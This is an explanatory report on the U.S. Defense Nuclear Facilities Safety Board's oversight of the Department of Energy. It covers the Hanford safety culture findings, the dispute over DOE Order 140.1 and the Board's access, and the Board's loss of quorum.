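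The Board's first finding was that a "chilled atmosphere" existed at the project. The project already knew about the technical issues Tamosaitis had raised and was tracking them. The damage came from how managers treated him. When the Board wrote its findings, he was still sitting in a basement office with no meaningful work, and colleagues took this as a warning. Several witnesses testified that raising a problem that added cost or delay would hurt a person's career. One senior safety expert expected to be removed next, and a senior DOE official confirmed under oath that this fear was reasonable. Another expert testified that employees avoided the site office's programme for handling their concerns because they believed its staff would "bury issues".

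The Board's second finding was that DOE and contractor managers suppressed technical dissent. Its main example was deposition velocity, the speed at which airborne particles settle on the ground. If particles settle quickly, fewer reach people downwind, so a value that is too high makes an accident look less dangerous. A Bechtel study in July 2009 put the right value for Hanford at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second. DOE policy required the project to use 1.0. The former head of the site office and DOE's chief of nuclear safety both testified that nobody had shared the study with them. In late 2010 a consultant hired by the chief of nuclear safety arrived at the same range.

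At a public hearing the Board held at Hanford in October 2010, a nuclear safety expert testified that the department's value could not be justified if people knew it was wrong for the site. At a debriefing afterwards, very senior DOE managers rebuked the expert. Witnesses disagreed about the exact words, but the Board had no doubt that the managers were hostile. The expert also reported being pressured to change the testimony, and refused to do so.

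The Board's other example concerned the risk of an accidental nuclear chain reaction. In August 2010 a review of old plutonium waste in Hanford's tanks found that the particles might be larger than the plant's safety analysis assumed. Nobody acted on the review until February 2011. The project then concluded that it might no longer be able to rule out a chain reaction, and the contractor running the waste tanks stopped work on the affected tanks.

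The Board asked the Secretary to take charge of correcting the safety culture at the plant, check that the corrections worked, and find out whether other sites had the same weaknesses. It also asked him to conduct a non-adversarial review of how Tamosaitis's removal and treatment were affecting the project.

### What the department disputed

Three weeks later, Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation but rejected much of its reasoning (Department of Energy, 2011). In a message published by the radio station KNKX, Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman had already told Hanford staff to expect this response.

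Chu relied on the 2010 review, in which department reviewers interviewed more than 250 employees and found the fundamentals of a strong safety culture in place, with some areas to improve. Most employees did not report a chilled environment or a fear of retaliation. The department's lawyers also found no evidence that DOE or its contractors had known of a technical report and tried to suppress it. Chu believed the Board had misunderstood several accounts of what people did, and he had asked to see its full investigative record.

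He had a fair point about the record, which the Board kept confidential. The department could not check the testimony against its own employees, although some of them may have talked because they were promised confidentiality. The word "suppress" is also stronger than some of the Board's evidence supports. The deposition study and the plutonium review both failed to reach people who needed them, but that could have been carelessness as easily as intent. The treatment of the expert witness is much harder to explain as carelessness.

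Chu's defence of the culture was weaker. The department cited the majority view in the 2010 review, but the reviewers had also written that "a number of individuals" had lost confidence in management's support for safety, and that these concerns were not isolated. The Board cited this minority, which matters more here because one engineer who keeps quiet may be the only person who knows about a fault.

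On 12 August the Board told the Department of Energy that it could not easily judge Chu's acceptance because he had rejected the findings, and gave him another 45 days. It also thought he had misread the third request, since he had offered only to support the Labor Department's inquiry into the alleged retaliation. In September Chu conceded some points. He called the 2010 review a snapshot in time and wrote that public comments had shown the need for more work. He also agreed that how people see a dispute can damage a site's safety culture, whoever is right.

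### What the department's own assessors found

Two more reviews soon followed, and they disagreed. In November 2011 an independent team, probably the industry experts Bechtel had engaged, found "no widespread evidence of a chilled atmosphere", according to slides by Pfaff (2012). The team did find that the project was persistently slow to resolve issues people had raised.

In January 2012 the department's independent oversight office reported on a new assessment, which used the NRC's methods and outside behavioural specialists. The Department of Energy's *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012), a set of briefing slides, describes a reluctance to raise safety concerns at both the site office and Bechtel. Some groups at Bechtel feared retaliation, but the site office's staff did not. The assessors also noted pressure from the construction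 schedule and concluded that managers did not fully appreciate how much work a healthy culture would take. Poneman accepted the findings for the department in February.

The assessors returned in early 2014 and found little change. Fletcher and Nartker (2014), in *ORP Employees Concerned Over New Mgmt. Approach for Bechtel at WTP*, reported that only 30 per cent of the site office's respondents felt they could openly challenge management decisions. Some staff said supervisors had warned them that filing a formal technical disagreement would limit their careers. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon overstated the result when he concluded that 70 per cent of these employees felt unable to speak freely about safety. Challenging a manager's decision is harder than reporting a hazard, and the same staff gave clearly higher scores when asked whether they could bring concerns to managers.

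The 2014 assessors also recorded that many site office employees feared the office was losing its independence, a worry that stems from the department's two roles. These employees complained that managers were downgrading or dropping their findings. Kevin Smith, who had taken over the office in 2013, wanted a more collaborative relationship with Bechtel so that the company would report its own faults. He thought this was working, and said Bechtel's staff competed with his own to report problems first.

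By 2015 survey results were better, especially at Bechtel. The scores below are averages from the surveys that the Department of Energy compared in that year's assessment, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent).

| To what extent... | Site office 2011 | Site office 2014 | Site office 2015 | Bechtel 2014 | Bechtel 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can openly challenge management decisions | 3.01 | 2.81 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.53 |
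| I can approach management with concerns | 3.55 | 3.56 | 3.77 | 3.40 | 4.02 |
| Management wants concerns reported and listens | 3.44 | 3.55 | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.87 |
| Concerns raised are addressed | 3.96 | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.32 | 3.63 |

All of Bechtel's gains in the table are statistically significant. At the site office, answers to only two of the questions changed significantly. Staff there felt freer to challenge managers in 2015 than in 2014, but in both years they were less confident than in 2011 that anyone would deal with a concern. This fits the independent team's complaint in 2011 that concerns were resolved slowly. The combination is worrying because people who speak up and see nothing happen may eventually stop speaking up.

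The site office had hired quickly, and its number of respondents rose from 95 to 148 between the last two surveys, so part of the improvement may come from new staff who have had fewer bad experiences there. Interviews also showed that some construction workers at Bechtel still believed that raising concerns affected layoffs and promotions, and some were still reluctant to report minor injuries because they expected to be blamed.

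### Beyond Hanford

The Board had also asked whether other sites had the same weaknesses. The department sent assessors to a planned plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, a waste plant at Savannah River, and the headquarters office that runs its nuclear clean-up, including the work at Hanford. Northwest News Network (2012) reported that most employees at headquarters took safety culture to mean ordinary industrial safety. Some senior managers did not think they were directly responsible for safety, and some staff feared retaliation for raising concerns. This matters because headquarters set the budgets and priorities that Hanford's managers were under pressure to meet.

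The department then asked its sites to assess themselves. Y-12 and other sites submitted their results in 2013 and 2014, and the department's independent oversight office evaluated the self-assessments. Self-assessment is inexpensive and can cover every site, but employees who distrust their managers have little reason to be frank in a review those managers run.

The Board followed up with public hearings, including one on 7 October 2014 in which Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz took part. After another in August 2015, Sean Sullivan, the Board member who later proposed abolishing the Board, judged that the culture at the Hanford plant was improving but not perfect, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Hanford Safety Culture Improving, but Significant Challenges Remain, Officials Say* (2015).

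The Department of Energy's chronology, *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, lists no correspondence between July 2015 and 30 July 2019, when the Board closed the recommendation. Chairman Bruce Hamilton wrote that the department had "adequately addressed the underlying causes" of the Board's concerns, ExchangeMonitor reported. The department's wider review of eight field offices and their contractors was still under way, and ran until November 2019. The Department of Energy (2020) reported that its emphasis on safety culture had heightened awareness of safety. But the review mainly examined how well managers monitored and maintained the culture, so it could not show whether employees had become more willing to speak up.

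### Weapon parts at Pantex and production pressure

The Board's investigation of quality checks on weapon safety components at Pantex also began with allegations from workers. A faulty component might look and fit like a good one, so the plant depends on the checks and on people who report skipped checks.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board suggested 19 improvements in October 2025. In a later letter, the Board (2026) explained that it had highlighted the five that would do most to ensure that staff make, buy and install these parts with care that matches their safety function. Unlike in 2011, the Board had no quorum, so it could not have turned the results into a formal recommendation. Two weeks after the department missed its April 2026 deadline to reply, the Board asked the Secretary how he planned to respond.

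The Board's staff had started related work on the electrical testers at Pantex, which check some weapon safety components and could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA took part in two meetings, then paused its support in March 2026 while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's authority.

The federal investigation covered one set of checks, so it does not establish that Pantex as a whole has a poor safety culture. But some workers' concerns were serious enough to lead to the investigation, and the investigators found plenty to improve.

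Production pressure is the other recurring theme, most obviously at Los Alamos, where the Board has objected that upgrades for making pits came ahead of safety work. In August 2025 the acting head of NNSA set up a team to improve pit production. According to the Board, the team's charter covered reducing safety basis requirements, simplifying waste policy and evaluating criticality controls. Some of those requirements may well be unnecessary, and removing them could free staff for more useful safety work. The Board's staff asked for the team's draft plan so they could judge the changes, but NNSA had not provided it by late April 2026.

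A healthy safety culture also requires sites to learn from each other's mistakes. In March 2025 the Board wrote to the department about its programme for sharing lessons from accidents and near misses. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) notes that the Board found significant gaps in the programme's coverage of nuclear safety.

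### The Board's own culture

The Board's own staff problems weakened its standing to criticize workplace culture elsewhere. Ten days after the Board's 2014 hearing with Moniz, *New Survey Results Show Increase in DNFSB Staff Dissatisfaction* (Nartker, 2014) reported that satisfaction among Board employees was at a four-year low. The Board was planning to assess its own safety culture.

Conditions at the Board itself got worse, and in the 2017 federal employee survey it scored about 39 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction. Two outside assessments in 2018 traced most of the trouble to the feud among the Board's members. They also found that staff and members had lost confidence in each other. Poor communication added to the distrust. Assessors had described much the same faults at Hanford.

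GAO found an improvement by 2025. The engagement score had reached 70 in 2024. The Board had appointed an executive director to run the staff, as Congress required in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and its members had moved from voting by written ballot towards discussing issues together. They had also agreed on rules for giving staff new work partway through the year, a practice that had caused friction.

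Some of the improvement came from replacing members, and all of those who served during the 2018 reviews have left. The same defence act generally stopped members from staying on after their terms expired, and Board officials told GAO that one purpose was to move out members who did not cooperate. The only exception is when a member must stay to preserve a quorum. When the acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, the Board had only two members and no quorum to preserve, so he could not stay. The rule therefore helped reduce the Board to one member, although the President and the Senate could have prevented this by filling the empty seats.

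GAO's count of 36 completed recommendations out of 41 is also slightly generous, because it includes four that the inspector general had not yet formally closed. The five unfinished ones covered the Board's membership, staffing, communication and procedures. Almost 60 per cent of the agency's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024, and several reorganisations since August 2024 had unsettled some staff. The score of 70 dates from before the Board lost its quorum.

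### Whether an outside body can change a culture

The Board wrote in 2011 that the corrections at Hanford would last only if the Secretary of Energy championed them. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist whom the department's 2015 assessors quoted, went further, arguing that a safety programme works when designers, operators and executives solve the problems that worry them most, and that the culture changes as their solutions become habits.

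The record at Hanford mostly supports him. By June 2011 about 1,600 people there had been trained to raise and resolve concerns, and Bechtel had put a retired admiral in charge of its culture programme. Assessors still found in 2014 that perceptions had barely changed. Bechtel's scores improved after the site office issued its most serious class of findings against the company, which prompted Bechtel to examine itself and write an improvement plan. The site office also controlled Bechtel's fee, and paid only about 48 per cent of the amount available for the second half of 2013. Bechtel had new senior leaders as well. These causes can't be separated, but all of them involved people who could replace managers or withhold money, which the Board cannot do.

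Outside oversight can also make the problem slightly worse if it adds to the workload of people who already feel rushed. In 2015 staff and managers at the site office complained that politics set their deadlines more than technical need did, and they counted the Board among the political influences, along with GAO, Washington state and the department's own headquarters.

The Board was more successful at exposing the problem. In 2010 the department reviewed the plant's safety culture and concluded that the fundamentals were sound. A more rigorous assessment later showed that this was too optimistic. The department might have looked again anyway, but it committed to that assessment, and to reviews at other sites, in its plan for responding to the Board's recommendation. Repeated surveys then showed outsiders that the first three years of effort had achieved little, which the department could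 not have learned from counting training sessions.

This worked because the department engaged with the Board. Chu replied within three weeks, publicly disputed the findings and then sent in assessors whose results undercut his position. In the Pantex case, the department had not replied by the end of April 2026.

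## What did DOE Order 140.1 restrict in 2018, and how was it undone?

The 1988 law gives the Board's engineers access to buildings, documents and people, and the Department of Energy (DOE) carries out that law through its own internal rules. On 14 May 2018, DOE replaced those rules with Order 140.1. The order excluded the less hazardous nuclear buildings, gave officials more reasons to refuse the Board's requests, and barred contractors from answering the Board until DOE told them to. Congress overruled most of this in December 2019, and DOE issued a new order six months later.

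### The manual that came before

Under the 1988 law, the Secretary of Energy had to give the Board "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary" for its work. The Secretary could refuse information to a person only if that person lacked the right security clearance or did not need the information for his or her duties.

From 1996 the department followed a manual that it had written with the Board's help. The last version, DOE's *Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2001), repeated the two legal grounds for refusal and added none. DOE recognised that an immature draft could confuse the Board and start pointless arguments, so it asked managers to explain how finished a document was. If the Board's staff still wanted it, the manager was supposed to hand it over. Board staff could generally observe DOE's internal briefings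 but not take part.

Contractor employees had to be "open, honest, and responsive" when the Board contacted them. They had to tell the department about these contacts and get its approval before promising any action, but they did not need permission to answer a question. The target for supplying an existing unclassified document was 15 working days.

The manual had faults. *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a review of the dispute by the audit agency GAO, reports that DOE complained the manual said the Board could reject the department's implementation plans. The law gives the Board no such power. The manual also went into great detail about forms, points of contact and signature schedules, which DOE wanted to move into optional guidance.

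### Why the department replaced it

DOE had been trying to rewrite the manual for more than a decade. In 2006 the Secretary told staff never to confuse the Board's advice with authority, and the department began drafting an order. It tried again in 2009 and 2011 but did not finish. In 2012 a DOE lawyer asked the Board to strike the words "and workers" from a proposed rule, arguing that the Board had no authority to investigate worker safety.

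The successful attempt began with complaints from the laboratories. In 2015 a commission that Congress had ordered reported that laboratory staff saw the Board as a constant source of over-strict requirements, even at laboratories that did no defence work. Some staff had mistaken the Board's passing observations for formal recommendations. In April 2017 the council of national laboratory directors told the department that it had let the Board become the "de facto regulator" of all DOE operations. President Trump had ordered agencies to review their regulations two months earlier, and DOE decided to treat its manual as a regulation.

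The laboratory directors were complaining mainly about DOE's own practices. DOE itself had extended the Board's advice about plutonium buildings to laboratories with no weapons work. A DOE policy on where the advice applied would have solved that problem without changing the Board's access.

A team from NNSA, other DOE offices and three laboratories, including Los Alamos, wrote the order between October 2017 and March 2018. The Board asked for the draft in December 2017. The department never formally provided it, but NNSA's administrator sent the Board's chairman a copy on 26 April 2018, 18 days before the order came out. The chairman replied with informal suggestions. NNSA accepted some but rejected his changes to the two most important provisions, which determined what buildings the order covered and who counted as the public.

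### What changed

The table sets the order beside the manual and the law as Congress later amended it.

| Subject | 2001 manual | Order 140.1 (May 2018) | Law since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings covered | All defense nuclear facilities | Hazard categories 1 and 2 only | All, whatever their category |
| Whose safety | The public and workers | People beyond the site boundary | The public, employees and contractors |
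| Who decides what the Board needs | The Board | Not stated | The Board |
| Drafts and internal meetings | Drafts supplied with a note on their status; Board staff may observe meetings | DOE may refuse, case by case | Open to the Board, which must not publish protected material |
| Grounds for refusal | No clearance, or no need for the person's duties | The same two and three more | The same two only |
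| Contractor staff | Answer the Board and inform DOE | Answer only when DOE formally tasks them | "Prompt and unfettered access" to personnel |

The order's three new grounds for refusal covered predecisional and other privileged records, information whose release would violate the Privacy Act, and requests without a "reasonable relationship" to the Board's functions. The third was the broadest because it let the department decide whether the Board's requests were relevant. The order still required the department to provide ready access but dropped the phrase "as the Board considers necessary", which left it unclear who decided what access was necessary.

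DOE left out category 3 buildings because an accident there would seriously harm only people nearby. Those people are mostly workers, whom the order also excluded by defining public health and safety as that of people outside the site boundary. The Board could still ask for the analysis behind a building's category to check that DOE had not ranked it too low.

The order also exempted any facility or activity with no potential to harm public health and safety. This could have exempted many category 2 buildings as well, because DOE defines a category 2 accident as one that causes significant harm on the site, and the order no longer counted anyone on the site as the public.

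DOE staff also had to agree on a single departmental policy position before they engaged with the Board. Under the earlier manual, the Board could comment while engineers were still choosing between options. If it heard only the settled position, its advice would come after managers had committed to a choice and changes had become more expensive.

### The department's case

Dan Brouillette, then Deputy Secretary of Energy, gave the fullest defence of the order at a Board hearing in Washington on 28 August 2018. According to the transcript, DNFSB's *First Public Hearing on the Department of Energy's Interface* (2018), he praised the Board's advice but insisted that on safe operations "the buck stops squarely at our door". He said DOE had blurred the line between its own responsibility and the role of outside advisers, and that the order would restore it.

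That worry is reasonable, because a manager who does whatever the Board's staff suggest may stop asking whether it makes sense, and after an accident it would be hard to say whose decision it had been. But the Board cannot order anything, so managers remain responsible for every decision whether or not the Board has read their drafts. The order also instructed managers to use their own judgement, which would have addressed the problem by itself.

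Brouillette's argument about drafts was better. He said the department's experts needed to offer ideas freely before it made a decision, and that both sides wasted effort when the Board pursued interim positions that DOE later dropped. He promised to share drafts case by case, once they were mature enough to be worth discussing. The manual had handled the same problem by labelling the draft and leaving the final choice to the Board.

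Brouillette said that DOE and contractor employees had special training for the hazards of their jobs and that many internal directives protected them. He welcomed the Board's advice on worker safety, but said it should not distract from protecting the public. He argued that Category 3 facilities "do not pose a risk to the public", so both agencies should concentrate on the more hazardous buildings. The Board had a small staff and would probably have concentrated on those buildings anyway.

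DOE explained its legal reasoning in staff training slides on the order. One of DOE's radiation-protection rules defines a member of the public as "an individual who is not a general employee", and general employees include contractors' staff. According to the slides, an NRC task force had found no substantive difference between how the two agencies treated co-located workers.

DOE's own evidence raised problems for this reading. The definition of "public" came from a DOE regulation, and the Board's statute left the term undefined. The same slides define adequate protection as measures that let a facility operate safely "for its workers and the surrounding community". They also quote the access clause in full, including the words about what the Board considers necessary, which DOE had left out of the order.

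The slides also list a more practical aim, to make contractors more efficient and cut costs. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the savings.

At the Board's second hearing, in November 2018, DOE's head of nuclear clean-up said the order applied to the department's staff, not the Board's, so it could not limit what the Board did. Energy Secretary Rick Perry made a similar argument in a December letter. The order had no legal force over the Board, but the Board gets its documents from DOE and contractor employees, who have to follow DOE's rules.

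### The Board's objection

The Board approved its first hearing on the order by three votes to one in May 2018, with Bruce Hamilton against. When he presided over the hearing in August as acting chairman, he said he had been wrong and now thought it extremely important.

Two other members described being surprised by the order. Daniel Santos said that DOE had briefed the Board in October 2017 and left him with the understanding that their relationship would not change. Joyce Connery asked what problem the order was meant to solve, given that DOE and the Board had worked together for 30 years. She noted that DOE had issued an accompanying 58-page desk reference, almost a page for each of the Board's 65 or so technical staff.

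In September all four members approved a letter to Perry, in which Hamilton (2018) wrote that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the Board's ability to do its job. The letter objected that DOE had given itself the power to decide which facilities could affect public health and safety, changed the definition of the public, and taken over the decision about what access the Board needed. It also objected that DOE had claimed a legal right it did not have to withhold deliberative information.

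On timing, Hamilton replied to Brouillette that Congress had asked the Board to give its views early in the design of new buildings, so that DOE could consider them before deciding. The Board could not do that if it saw only final documents. He offered to help revise the order if Perry suspended it, but Perry kept it in force.

### The 29 per cent estimate

DNFSB's *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1*, a set of staff slides that all four Board members approved in October 2018, estimated that the order would leave 29 per cent of defense nuclear facilities open to the Board. The staff expected the Board's oversight to shrink significantly at most sites and end at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. In 2020 the Board counted more than 150 defense nuclear facilities, so 29 per cent would have been about 45.

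The staff made the estimate by removing the facilities that the order could exempt from the full list. The hazard category exemption is easy to apply, but the exemption for work that cannot harm the public depends on how officials interpret it. The staff seem to have counted both. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a category 2 facility, so the category exemption alone would not have removed it. The staff must have assumed that an accident there would mainly threaten people on the site.

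The staff wrote that the order "could" limit oversight to 29 per cent of the facilities, which is best read as a warning about what the order allowed. No evidence suggests that DOE ever closed the other 71 per cent to the Board. The exemptions removed the department's instruction to cooperate but did not forbid cooperation, so each site could decide for itself.

The slides are more persuasive on workers because they list the Board's earlier work on worker safety, which included at least 13 recommendations and 21 of its 41 technical reports. One recommendation concerned Building 235-F at Savannah River, where the calculated dose from a fire, without any protective measures, was 27,000 rem, many times a fatal dose. More than 1,000 people routinely worked nearby, and none of them counted as members of the public under the order's definition. Between 2013 and 2015, DOE removed combustible material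 and electrical equipment from the building and installed fire alarms.

### What the department refused

DOE listed its own recent refusals in the training slides, as examples for staff:

- meetings of the expert groups that study nuclear explosive safety
- team meetings on revising DOE's main nuclear safety regulation
- a draft of Order 140.1 itself
- a review of the updated safety analysis for the Savannah River tritium facilities
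- an on-site review of the safety analysis for transport at Los Alamos

The Board later issued formal recommendations on three of these subjects: tritium in 2019, the nuclear safety rules in 2020 and on-site transport in 2024. So the department was closing off subjects about which the Board had, or would soon have, serious concerns. The transport refusal also fits badly with Brouillette's testimony that the Board's oversight of movements within defense nuclear facilities was "wholly appropriate".

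The longest dispute was over nuclear explosive safety studies at Pantex, in which a group of experts checks the procedures, tools and buildings used to work on a weapon for gaps in the safety measures. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations, deliberate and write a report. Official reports from 1993 to 2018 mention the Board's staff at these meetings, including the deliberations. In spring 2018, around the time of the order, an NNSA official told the Board that its staff could no longer attend the deliberations.

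The Board protested in June 2019. NNSA replied in August that the experts needed to speak openly and that its own senior leaders stayed away for the same reason. It offered the Board a briefing after each session. In October the Board answered that its staff could not do independent analysis from other people's summaries, and it directed the staff to attend every phase.

NNSA had a fair point about its leaders, since an expert might hesitate to contradict a boss in the room. But the Board's staff supervise no one at Pantex, and they had been watching for about 25 years. A summary would also tend to leave out how the experts disagreed and what they decided to let pass, which is the most useful part for an overseer.

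The remaining evidence concerns delays. DOE officials said the department gave the Board more than 4,000 documents between May 2018 and June 2020. In the second half of 2019, the Board reported several delays to Congress but only one outright denial, which concerned the Pantex meetings. In January 2020 it wrote to the Secretary about five requests at Los Alamos that had gone unanswered, some for four months. The site's clean-up office supplied most of the information shortly afterwards. The same happened after a letter in May about ten requests at Savannah River.

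GAO traced these delays to local offices. At Los Alamos, DOE's clean-up office sent every request through one central reviewer, while NNSA let its contractor reply directly. At Savannah River, the clean-up office let contractors reply directly, while NNSA required five senior managers to approve each document before it left the site. The clean-up office there handled about 3,700 requests between January 2017 and July 2020, compared with about 550 at NNSA, but NNSA's typical response time rose more. Both offices worked under the same order, so its wording cannot fully explain the delays, though it did give cautious managers a reason to add approvals.

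Order 140.1 also confused contractors, and those at three sites told GAO they did not know whether they could speak to the Board's staff without a federal official present. A contractor at Y-12 struggled to write local procedures because the order seemed to require bigger changes than DOE's leaders had described at the hearings. At Hanford, one contractor was still following the 2001 manual in January 2020 because nobody had put the new order into its contract.

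Losing the manual also caused problems at Pantex. Under the manual, DOE consulted the Board's staff while it wrote implementation plans. After accepting Recommendation 2019-1, on accident controls at the plant, DOE wrote the plan without consulting them. The Board judged the plan inadequate, repeated the recommendation and held a public meeting in December 2019. DOE agreed to start again, and the Board accepted the new plan in September 2020. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that involving the Board's staff earlier would have helped. The order was supposed to make the department more efficient, but it probably delayed the plan by most of a year.

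### How Congress answered

In its conference report on energy spending for fiscal 2019, Congress told DOE to seek comments on the order from the public and the Board and report back, according to *ECA Update* (2018), the newsletter of the Energy Communities Alliance, a group of communities near DOE sites. The Board held a third hearing in Albuquerque in February 2019 and heard from members of the public and the managers of three DOE field offices.

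In April 2019 Hamilton told a House subcommittee that the Board unanimously believed the order directly conflicted with a plain reading of the law. He said that DOE's orders did not bind the Board and that he saw little direct risk to its access, but he was concerned that it might have to rely on subpoenas, which would slow its work.

The defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law on 20 December 2019, settled most of the legal dispute. It made these changes to the Board's statute:

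- The Secretary now had to provide "prompt and unfettered access", where the old law had required "ready access".
- The access applied without regard to the hazard or risk category that the Secretary had assigned to a facility.
- Lack of clearance and lack of need became the only reasons for which the Secretary could deny a person information.
- The Board's mission expressly included the health and safety of employees and contractors.
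- The Board could not publish deliberative or other legally protected information that DOE gave it.
- The Board and the Secretary each had to report to Congress twice a year on any written requests that the Secretary had denied.

Congress required the Board to keep deliberative material confidential, which confirmed that the Board was entitled to see it. The rule also met some of the department's concern about candour, since experts could argue over a draft without expecting their words to appear in a public report.

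Congress did not define "prompt". In a March 2020 memorandum to its staff, the Board took the word to mean without unreasonable delay, which is still open to dispute. The reports to Congress cover denials, so they may omit officials who simply do not reply. The law also sets no penalty for refusing.

A larger question was how to read the exception for a person who "does not need such access in connection with the duties of such person". The Board read it as a test for individuals, so the Secretary could refuse a weapons file to a Board accountant, for example, but not to the Board as a whole. NNSA's general counsel told GAO that the department had no written interpretation. Some DOE and NNSA lawyers suggested that the clause allowed refusals beyond the usual need-to-know test, but they did not explain how far. A broad reading could have brought back many of the restrictions Congress had just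 removed.

### The replacement order

Days before the defence act became law, Congress told DOE, in a statement accompanying its spending bill, to "collaborate with the DNFSB" on the Board's concerns. DOE instead drafted changes to the order alone to match the amended statute, and sent them to the Board on 26 February 2020. The Board's chairman replied two days later that the draft would "satisfactorily resolve the statutory concerns", but he also wanted a separate agreement on day-to-day matters.

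The department did not issue the new order until 15 June, and in the meantime some officials still applied the old one. In April, almost four months after the amendments became law, an NNSA official cited Order 140.1 when turning a resident inspector away from deliberations at Pantex. The Board's chairman complained to the Secretary. A week later NNSA's administrator agreed to admit the Board's staff for a trial period, but only as observers, and kept the right to exclude them if the chairman of the deliberating group asked. This only partly restored their earlier access, since they had watched the deliberations for years before 2018.

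Order 140.1A removed the provisions that conflicted with the statute. *DOE O 140.1A, Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Do, 2020), the department's summary of the order, lists the remaining exemptions. They no longer include Category 3 buildings and are mainly exclusions that Congress had written into the law.

The new order repeated the need-to-know clause without interpreting it and did not restore the manual's steps for consulting the Board on implementation plans. The order's desk reference was an internal DOE document of suggested approaches, so the department could change it without asking the Board.

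### What GAO found

GAO published its review, which Congress had requested, in October 2020. The auditors first compared the order line by line with the statute as it stood in 2018. They then used the manual, annual reports, past recommendations, inspectors' weekly reports and legal opinions to work out what the two agencies had done in practice. They also interviewed officials, inspectors and contractors at the five sites with resident inspectors, and visited Los Alamos, Pantex and Savannah River.

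GAO compared the order with the statute and found four conflicts. The order changed who decides what access the Board needs, restricted predecisional information, exempted category 3 buildings and added the Privacy Act as a reason for refusal. GAO also found that the order broke with two long-standing practices, the Board's oversight of worker safety and its attendance at the Pantex deliberations.

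The strongest evidence that the Board's role covered worker safety came from DOE's own records. DOE had discussed that role in its annual reports to Congress from 1992 to 2015. GAO counted at least seven Board recommendations on worker safety since 1990, and DOE had accepted all of them without questioning the Board's authority. The Board counted 13, probably because the two agencies counted differently.

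DOE objected that GAO had no basis for finding the order inconsistent with the law. Its draft legal opinion, which it had given GAO, argued that "public" excluded workers because of how the Atomic Energy Act defines public liability. GAO replied that agencies may change a policy if they explain why, and that the draft did not explain why DOE had abandoned its earlier position. The draft also did not address the four conflicts with the statute, and DOE never finalised it. DOE officials also told GAO that they had long disagreed with the Board about workers. The lawyer's comment in 2012 supports this, but DOE had kept accepting the Board's recommendations.

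GAO's legal findings are solid because readers can check them against the two texts. Its evidence from the sites is narrower because the auditors chose the three they visited partly for their known refusals or delays. Their examples illustrate what could go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it did.

GAO recommended that the two agencies write a formal agreement, including a shared interpretation of the need-to-know clause, and both accepted. DOE also agreed to write clearer guidance on document requests, but refused to provide more training on the new order because it considered its existing training adequate. Some contractor liaisons had told GAO they had received none.

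### The agreements of 2022

The agreement took another 16 months. Barber (2022), in *DOE, DNFSB nail down details of board oversight*, reported that the department and the Board signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022, pledging full cooperation on safety at the weapons sites. Around the start of June they completed a 19-page supplement with key details. For the first time since 2018, the two agencies had both accepted the rules for working together, as they had under the old manual.

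An agreement between agencies is easier to abandon than a law because it works only as long as the leaders of both agencies want it to. It also cannot change the statute, so the need-to-know clause still has the same wording that the department's lawyers suggested could be read more broadly. In March 2026 a new memorandum reopened the argument over access.

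## Can the department decide for itself what the Board may see?

Since early 2026, the department has in practice been deciding for itself what the Board may see. On 10 March, two senior officials told its field offices not to give the Board drafts and to ask headquarters about any request that might fall outside the Board's authority. By the end of June, NNSA had turned down eight requests, and others had gone unanswered for months. The law allows only two reasons for refusal, lack of a security clearance and lack of need, and none of the reasons NNSA gave clearly fits either.

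The law's wording does support the department on a few points. The Board replied at length in April, but by then it had only one member.

### How the Board fell to one member

The Board lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Vice chairman Thomas Summers became acting chairman. The only other member was Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist who had joined in 2024 after two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River National Laboratory. Summers's second term ended on 18 October 2025, and Lee has been the only member since. *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that her term ends in October 2027.

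When Summers left, President Trump had not nominated anyone to the Board since returning to office, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB formally cites departure of Acting Chair Summers* (2025). Summers said he understood that the White House was vetting a couple of people, and that he and Lee had each waited about two years from the White House's first call to Senate confirmation. At that pace, a candidate first called in October 2025 would be confirmed around October 2027, just as Lee's term ends. The rule that forced Summers out would also apply to her, so the Board would then have no members unless new ones had joined.

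Within 180 days of the end of a member's term, the President must by law either nominate a successor or send the Senate Armed Services Committee his reasons for not doing so and a plan. He must then repeat the explanation at least every 90 days. For Summers's seat, the first deadline was 16 April 2026. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline. In mid-September the Board still had one member, and New Mexico legislators were asking Trump to fill the other seats.

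### What the Board can do without a quorum

Congress had planned for the Board losing its quorum, but only for a year. During that year, according to DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the chair may use the Board's powers in consultation with another member. Before making a recommendation or starting an investigation, the chair must notify the defence committees in Congress that the Board has lost its quorum, wait 30 days and get another member to agree. The chair must also report each recommendation or investigation to the committees within 30 days.

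So for much of 2025 Summers could have issued a recommendation with Lee's agreement, but he did not. The Board sent the results of its investigation of weapon parts at Pantex on 17 October, the day before Summers's term ended. That was too late to give the department its 30 days to comment on a draft recommendation.

Once Summers left, Lee had nobody to consult, so the arrangement stopped working more than three months before the year ended on 31 January 2026. Since then the Board has not been able to make a formal recommendation, even about an imminent danger.

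The Board has kept some of its other powers, Summers told ExchangeMonitor in *DNFSB authority reduced with only one member*. The staff can still inspect sites, review documents and write to the department. The Board can hold a hearing with fewer than three members. A subpoena needs only the signature of the chair or a member the chair has designated, so Lee may be able to issue one, depending on what Summers arranged before he left. Her July 2026 report to Congress does not mention any subpoenas.

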